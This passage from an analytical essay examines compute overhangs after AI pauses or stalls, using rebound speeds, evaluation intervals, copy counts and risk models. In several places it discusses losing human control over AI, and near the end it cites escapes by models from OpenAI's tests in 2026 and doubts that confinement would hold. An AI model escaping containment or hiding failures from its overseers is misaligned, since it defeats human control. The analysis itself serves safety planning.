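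| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Shared safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Cheaper monitoring can help even more, and could make an agreement possible between countries with equal compute.

The general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, is much more robust than any of these dates, which depend heavily on invented numbers. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values that countries are assumed to place on survival and control. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If the example used the much higher risks of catastrophe from that simulation, cooperation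 would be supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone.

A five-year pause like Plan A's looks impossible in the basic example, but under Plan A compute would by then be growing 1.3- to 2-fold a year instead of fourfold. With growth in the middle of that range, the response time would stay above 6.9 months for about five years, according to Gan's catch-up equation. But Plan A would also make the countries more alike by publishing research and spreading chips. Between equally capable countries, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can last only if a small lead is not decisive.

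### How a pause could end

How abruptly AI progress resumes after a repeal depends on what the law had limited. If the law had only made companies wait to use a better model, they could use it for research within a day. They could move chips from serving customers to research in weeks, but a larger training run would take months and new chip factories would take years.

A fixed expiry date gives companies time to plan larger runs, test methods at small scale and order chips to arrive just before the pause ends. Several companies might then start enormous runs in the same week. However, a fixed date also reduces the temptation to cheat near the end. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 cannot catch up before the leader restarts.

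A country or company that evaded the pause would be able to use the stock while the others kept to the rules. MIRI's draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a small hidden cluster could not train a very large model. But it could exceed the 10<sup>22</sup> limit in 18 days, and better algorithms would make such runs more useful every year. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused algorithms could leak or be stolen, which would help others whether or not the pause held. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a complete and permanent halt partly because the chance that somebody secretly builds superintelligence grows the longer the halt lasts.

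A government could avoid a jump by raising its cap on training runs gradually. The table is for the three-year case of that cap, with 43-fold spare compute. It assumes that chips and algorithms keep growing at their old rates.

| Yearly rise in the permitted size of runs | Years until the cap stops mattering | Speed of progress compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10.5 | 1.1 times |
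| 10-fold | 3.6 | 1.4 times |
| 100-fold | 1.1 | 2.3 times |

After an overnight repeal, labs that trained two successive models in three months each could progress at about four times the old rate. Raising the cap tenfold each year would prevent most of that acceleration, but governments would have to enforce it for longer than the original pause. Raising it fivefold each year would require another decade of enforcement. Governments often keep part of a ban when they lift it, as they did with research on recombinant DNA. A domestic law could therefore plausibly end gradually, though a treaty that collapsed in a crisis would not.

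### The argument for racing ahead

Some people concerned about AI's dangers have concluded that labs should advance as fast as possible to avoid an overhang. They argue that if the smartest AI systems always need a large share of the world's chips, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of fast, powerful copies, so capability rises in steps small enough for people to adapt. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out and rejects this argument. The essay reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly.

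The three-year case supports part of the argument. If labs never stop, people have three years to watch effective compute rise 1,840-fold. If a cap on capability held for three years and then vanished, they might have less than one year to watch the same rise. But a lab that never paused would reach each level at least as early, because even a full recovery only returns the frontier to its old trend. Pausing therefore gives people more time before intermediate systems exist but less time with them. How much that matters depends on what people can learn only from those systems.

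The essay's main reply is that capability may have thresholds. Even after labs had used up their spare chips, an AI that needed much of the world's compute might be just clever enough to find far better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster systems could soon follow. The essay compares this to human evolution, which was gradual for humans but far too fast for other animals to adapt to. The analogy makes a threshold conceivable but gives little reason to expect one at any particular level of AI.

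Racing instead of pausing would not remove the overhang in chips for running models. Even if developers used every chip for training, those chips would be free to run models once training ended. GPT-4's training chips could probably have run more than 1,000 copies of it.

The essay also argues that researchers have to solve many alignment problems one after another, so a faster supply of new models would not help them much. It adds that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, and treats this as evidence that the 2023 argument was an excuse. Altman's motives do not affect whether the argument is correct, but the construction does show a practical weakness in it, because a race attracts money that pays for more chips. If growth then stopped because of a law, an accident or a shortage of data, the race would have left a larger stock of chips behind. Someone who mainly feared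 spare hardware would have more reason to limit chip production, as Forethought suggests, than to train larger models sooner.

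## Does a fast resumption shorten warning and raise the danger?

The harm from having less time with intermediate systems depends on how early people can see the recovery coming and on whether AI is more dangerous when it advances quickly.

### Signs of a recovery

Outsiders can watch for new data centers, large chip orders, better test results, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Construction gives the longest warning, because data centers and chip factories take years to build and satellite images show the work. But this warning helps only if the recovery depends on new construction.

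| Kind of stall | Construction and chip orders | Tests and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | One to three years' notice if labs need new data centers, but little if someone rents idle chips | Probably change gradually, as investors return step by step |
| Compute freeze | Years of notice while companies rebuild factories or power plants | Keep changing during the freeze, because labs use most better methods at once |
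| Data shortage | Little use, because building never stopped | Probably the first public sign |
| Missing method | Little use, for the same reason | May look unimpressive until the new method is about to overtake the old ones |
| Cap on training runs | Show how large the stock is, but not when labs will use it | Reveal nothing about larger runs until the cap ends, though the date may be public |

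During a data shortage, a lab's building sites look much the same a month before a breakthrough as two years before it. The lab's researchers would know earlier than outsiders, because they would try the new idea in small training runs and then spend three to nine months on a large one. Outsiders would depend on what the lab chose to tell them.

Even evaluators with access to a lab may be unable to share what they learn. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. For the same reason, a lab would likely remove details of a method that had just ended a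 stall.

Incidents are the least dependable warning sign after a jump, because they happen only once a model capable of causing harm is in use. If a lab skips several levels of capability in one training run, nobody sees the accidents that the intermediate models would have caused. Existing models will still cause incidents during the stall, and people can improve their defences in response, but those incidents may reveal little about a much stronger model.

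### How far models could move between tests

Test results would therefore matter most in the stalls that leave spare chips. A common measure is a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models now reach up to 27 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, found the same pace, about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not come by November.

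With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a jump restored one missed year of progress, the horizon would go from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The six months of progress that money might buy after an investment bust would roughly triple the horizon, and the 18 months stored in a 43-fold stock of chips would multiply it by about 32.

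The trend behind these multiples is more certain than the 27-hour starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Current models are far above that range, so a tenfold increase from 27 hours should be a large improvement.

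A fast resumption might still change less in practice than on the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. This gap partly helps with warning time, because tests that overstate what models can do in the real world give earlier warning, though they may also cause some false alarms.

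How much a model can change between two tests depends on what triggers a new test. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2024 safety frameworks called for new tests after a four- to sixfold increase in effective compute, or after three to six months of further fine-tuning. The table applies intervals like these to three rates of progress. The fastest is roughly the rate labs could reach if a three-year cap on training runs ended suddenly and they trained two larger models in six months.

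| Rate of progress | Doubling time of horizons | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.6 months |
| Twice the old rate | 1.8 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 months |
| Four times the old rate | 0.9 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1.7 months |

If a rule requires tests every six months, horizons would grow threefold between tests at the old rate but a hundredfold during the fastest recovery. A rule based on effective compute would work better because tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, which keeps horizon growth between tests at about 3.6-fold at any of these rates. But during the fastest recovery, evaluators would have to finish each round in less than two months. A single run that raises effective compute tenfold would also go well past the trigger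 unless the lab tested the model partway through training.

Evaluators would also need harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Tasks ten times as long would take ten times as many hours, and each attempt would occupy a specialist for two months. If evaluators began this work only after a tenfold jump, their results would come at least two months late. A stall gives them time to do this work in advance.

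A rule triggered by unusually fast progress could miss a rebound. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. A lab that doubled its pace by using chips stored during a stall might not meet the second condition, even though outsiders would have just as little time to react.

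A doubled pace may already be normal at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that the lab's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If AI keeps speeding up research, recovery from a future stall would start at a faster pace than in the worked example.

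### Many copies at once

Spare chips shorten warning in another way, because the first model with a dangerous ability could run in very large numbers from its first day. Running a model takes about a third as many operations for each token as training it. The chips that trained a model can therefore process three times as many tokens in the same period when they run it:

copies = 3 × training tokens / (length of training in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

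If a model is trained with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations on 280 trillion tokens over 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds, the training chips could then run about nine million copies of it, each processing ten tokens a second, roughly twice as fast as a person reads. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, and at a tenth of the efficiency they could run about 900,000 copies. The much lower figure of 1,000 or so copies of GPT-4 on its training chips is for installations, each of which can serve many users at the same time.

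Suppose that a stall leaves the lab with 43 times as many chips. If it uses them all to train a larger model on more text, both the model and the text grow about 6.6-fold. The chips could then run about 6.6 times as many copies as before, or between 6 million and 60 million. If the lab instead finds a way to make a better model of the old size, it could run 43 times as many copies, or between about 40 million and 400 million. After a compute freeze, the number of copies would grow only if new methods let models run on less compute.

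Under steady progress, the first model with the dangerous ability would appear earlier, when fewer chips were available to run it. Chips would eventually become just as plentiful, but the number of copies would grow over months and years, giving people time to find the model's faults while its reach was still limited. After a stall, only the lab's caution or a shortage of customers would limit the number of copies at first.

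### Risk per month and risk per step

Gan's model shows that a delay followed by a rush need not be more dangerous than steady progress, even though it gives less warning and even if people learn nothing from the delay. The model separates two sources of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *State hazard* is the risk per month of having an AI model of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the risk of advancing to a stronger AI model whose properties nobody knows yet. A lab that moves slowly keeps each risky model in use for longer but takes the same steps.

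Add up the risk over all levels of capability, from F = 0 to F = 1:

H = ∫ [h(F) / v(F) + k(F)] dF

In this equation, h is the state hazard at each level, k is the step hazard and v is the lab's speed, so 1/v is the time it spends on each unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a lab that develops AI at full speed over 18 months, which makes H equal to 1.386, and assigns half of H to the state hazard and half to the step hazard. The 75 percent is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that others give far lower figures, such as medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

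If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the probability of catastrophe, because k stays the same and the lab spends longer at every level. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent raises that probability by 5.4 percentage points.

A pause differs because chips accumulate while the lab waits. During a 12-month pause at the start, the lab keeps using a fairly safe model with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds only 0.028 to H. According to the catch-up equation, the lab then crosses the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about three quarters of it. Most of the danger lies near the end, where the lab spends a little over a quarter less time with each model. Over the whole period, the faster pace cuts the state hazard by 29 percent, or 0.201. H therefore changes by 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173,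 and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points to 70.3 percent.

Gan's formula gives the result for pauses that start later:

| Start of the 12-month pause | Risk added while waiting | Risk saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70.3% |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70.1% |
| Month 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 73.6% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75.0% |
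| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 82.7% |

A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab spends a year with a model that is already dangerous. The break-even date depends on the danger rising steeply with capability. If every model carried the same state hazard, a pause without learning would always raise the risk, because it would lengthen the whole period. The date doesn't depend on the 75 percent figure, since a lower overall risk would shrink both columns equally.

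In this calculation, the early pause is worthwhile only because of the rebound. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the lab would save no time afterwards, and waiting would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. On these assumptions, an overhang is a benefit. Few people who worry about overhangs would accept that, and with good reason, because Gan's step hazard doesn't depend on how quickly the steps follow one another.

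### When faster steps are riskier steps

Gan assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A lab that moves twice as fast has twice the risk each month for half as many months, and so the same risk for each step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a more general case, in which risk per month grows with speed raised to a power ζ. Dividing by speed gives the risk of each step:

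risk per step ∝ v<sup>ζ</sup> / v = v<sup>ζ − 1</sup>

Going faster makes each step safer when ζ is below 1, makes no difference to the risk per step when ζ is 1, and makes each step more dangerous when ζ is above 1. If ζ is 2, for instance, a lab that moves four times as fast takes four times the risk with each step.

Putting other values of ζ into Gan's scenario gives the following changes in the probability of catastrophe. The pauses start at month 0, and safety research still achieves nothing.

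| How step hazard per month grows with speed | After a 12-month pause | After a 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | −4.7 points | −13.3 points |
| ζ = 1.5 | −1.1 points | +5.4 points |
| With the square of speed (ζ = 2) | +2.7 points | +19.9 points |

For the one-year pause, the result changes sign when ζ is about 1.6. The longer pause is more sensitive to ζ because research is eight times as fast when it resumes. A long stall with a large overhang could be far worse than a short one if speed makes steps riskier, but it is safer if speed doesn't.

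Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could well be above 1 if a fixed number of people have to examine each model before the lab builds the next. Two large changes may also be harder to understand when they arrive together than when they arrive a year apart. But other safeguards work equally well for any number of steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. Automatic monitoring of AI agents might be similar. ζ is probably near 1 for modest changes of pace and higher for a recovery so fast that safety teams have to skip some of their work.

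Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more favorable to speed because they expect governments to respond to danger. In their main model, society can give up some consumption to reduce risk, and it becomes more willing to do so as it gets richer. Once it has begun to make such sacrifices, faster progress lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

where β is how strongly risk falls when people consume less, and γ, which must be above 1 here, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is 2, a common estimate, the limit is above 2, so even risk that grew with the square of speed would not reverse the conclusion. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and may easily be high.

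This argument applies poorly to the end of a stall. It assumes that governments choose the best policy at every moment, but a government that faces several years of AI progress in six months may not even have held its first hearing. The argument also concerns faster growth in all technology, not just in AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth does great harm. In it, the danger at any moment is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of the time that has passed, because protective tools and policies improve with time regardless of technology. Civilization may survive if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, since the total risk is then finite, but catastrophe is certain if technology grows faster than that. When protection improves in this way, a pause is desirable because it gives protection time to improve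 before technology advances further.

### The time gained and the time lost

Safety research is the most obvious protection that could improve during a pause, and in Gan's scenario it matters far more than the rebound. Gan estimates, again from the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. At that rate, about nine months of research would offset even the 20-point rise in the last row of the table. If a lab moves its capability researchers' compute to safety for the first 12 months and then develops AI at its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

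*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, criticizes people who conclude that a pause would do harm merely because it would cause an overhang. An overhang might only make a pause less useful. It would make a pause harmful only if most progress on alignment comes from studying models close to superhuman level, and the rebound is so fast that researchers reach each level of capability knowing less than they would have without the pause.

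The essay focuses on the claim about speed. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken two years without a pause. Researchers lose valuable time only if a rebound gets through that stretch much faster, perhaps in a few months. The essay argues that labs probably couldn't use up an overhang that quickly, because a pause would reduce demand for everything they need, from chip factories to new recruits, and because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A pause also clearly helps if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

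In Gan's catch-up figures, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start then covers the 18-month period in 11.2 months. Researchers gain 12 months with the early model and lose 6.8 with its successors. If they learn at a steady rate in each phase, the pause leaves them ahead unless they learn more than about 1.8 times as much per month from the later models as from the early one. For a 36-month pause, which cuts the 18 months to 3.6, the threshold is 2.5 times. If the lab jumped over the whole period in a single run, researchers would lose all 18 months, and the 12-month pause would leave them behind even if they learned no faster from the later models than from the early one.

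Gan finds that the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, because early knowledge protects more of the development that follows. The rise in productivity tests a belief that people who oppose pauses often hold, that later months are worth many times more because today's models can already help with safety research and some failures may appear only in systems clever enough to hide them. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful for the strongest models, and waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by just three more points. These results assume that the lab returns to its original pace after the pause, so they give less support to a pause followed by a rush.

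AI could also do much of the safety work during a rebound. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that accelerating progress may leave very little calendar time to react, and concludes that AI will have to speed up work on reducing risks too. With millions of copies available, AI might do a great deal of research in a few months. But people would have to trust those copies with the work before having much time to check them, and legislatures would not meet any sooner.

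One commenter on the 2023 essay objects to its claim about demand. The commenter agrees that little except better hardware would build up during a complete halt to AI research, but thinks that the only pause governments are likely to impose, a cap on the largest training runs, would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. Existing models are valuable enough to keep people buying chips and looking for better algorithms. Smaller companies would also have time to catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be ready to race when the cap ended. In the three-year case, the commenter is right that a cap would create a much larger overhang than the essay suggests.

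Commenters also disagree about what researchers would work on during such a cap. One fears that they would turn to new designs that are harder to align than language models, but also sees a benefit, since they might build more useful agents out of existing models, whose reasoning people can still read. Another proposes delaying chip factories instead, because companies can't make up for a factory that opens five years late the way programmers can make up for lost time in software. Forethought makes a similar case for limiting chips first.

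### Pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now argues that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until AI can match people in general and then pause briefly before full deployment. The paper compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal condition and considers only the interests of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could extend this to around 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. Waiting for safety to improve can still be worthwhile, but people die during each year of delay.

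Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good and, according to Gan, lists a compute overhang among the ways it could backfire. An early pause can still pass Bostrom's test. In Gan's scenario without safety learning, the 12-month pause at the start delays the final system by 5.2 months. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent die each year, so about 1 percent would die during that delay. The pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 percent to 29.7 percent, a proportional gain of 19 percent.

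Whether a late pause helps depends on how safe the finished system is while the lab holds it back. By the end of Gan's full-speed path, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe for each month the lab keeps the final model in operation. Pausing at that point makes sense only if confining the model to the lab removes nearly all of that risk. The escapes from OpenAI's tests in 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would, although those models were much weaker. Chips would also accumulate during the pause, and at Gan's rate of growth, a lab that held the system back for a year could release four times as many copies afterward.
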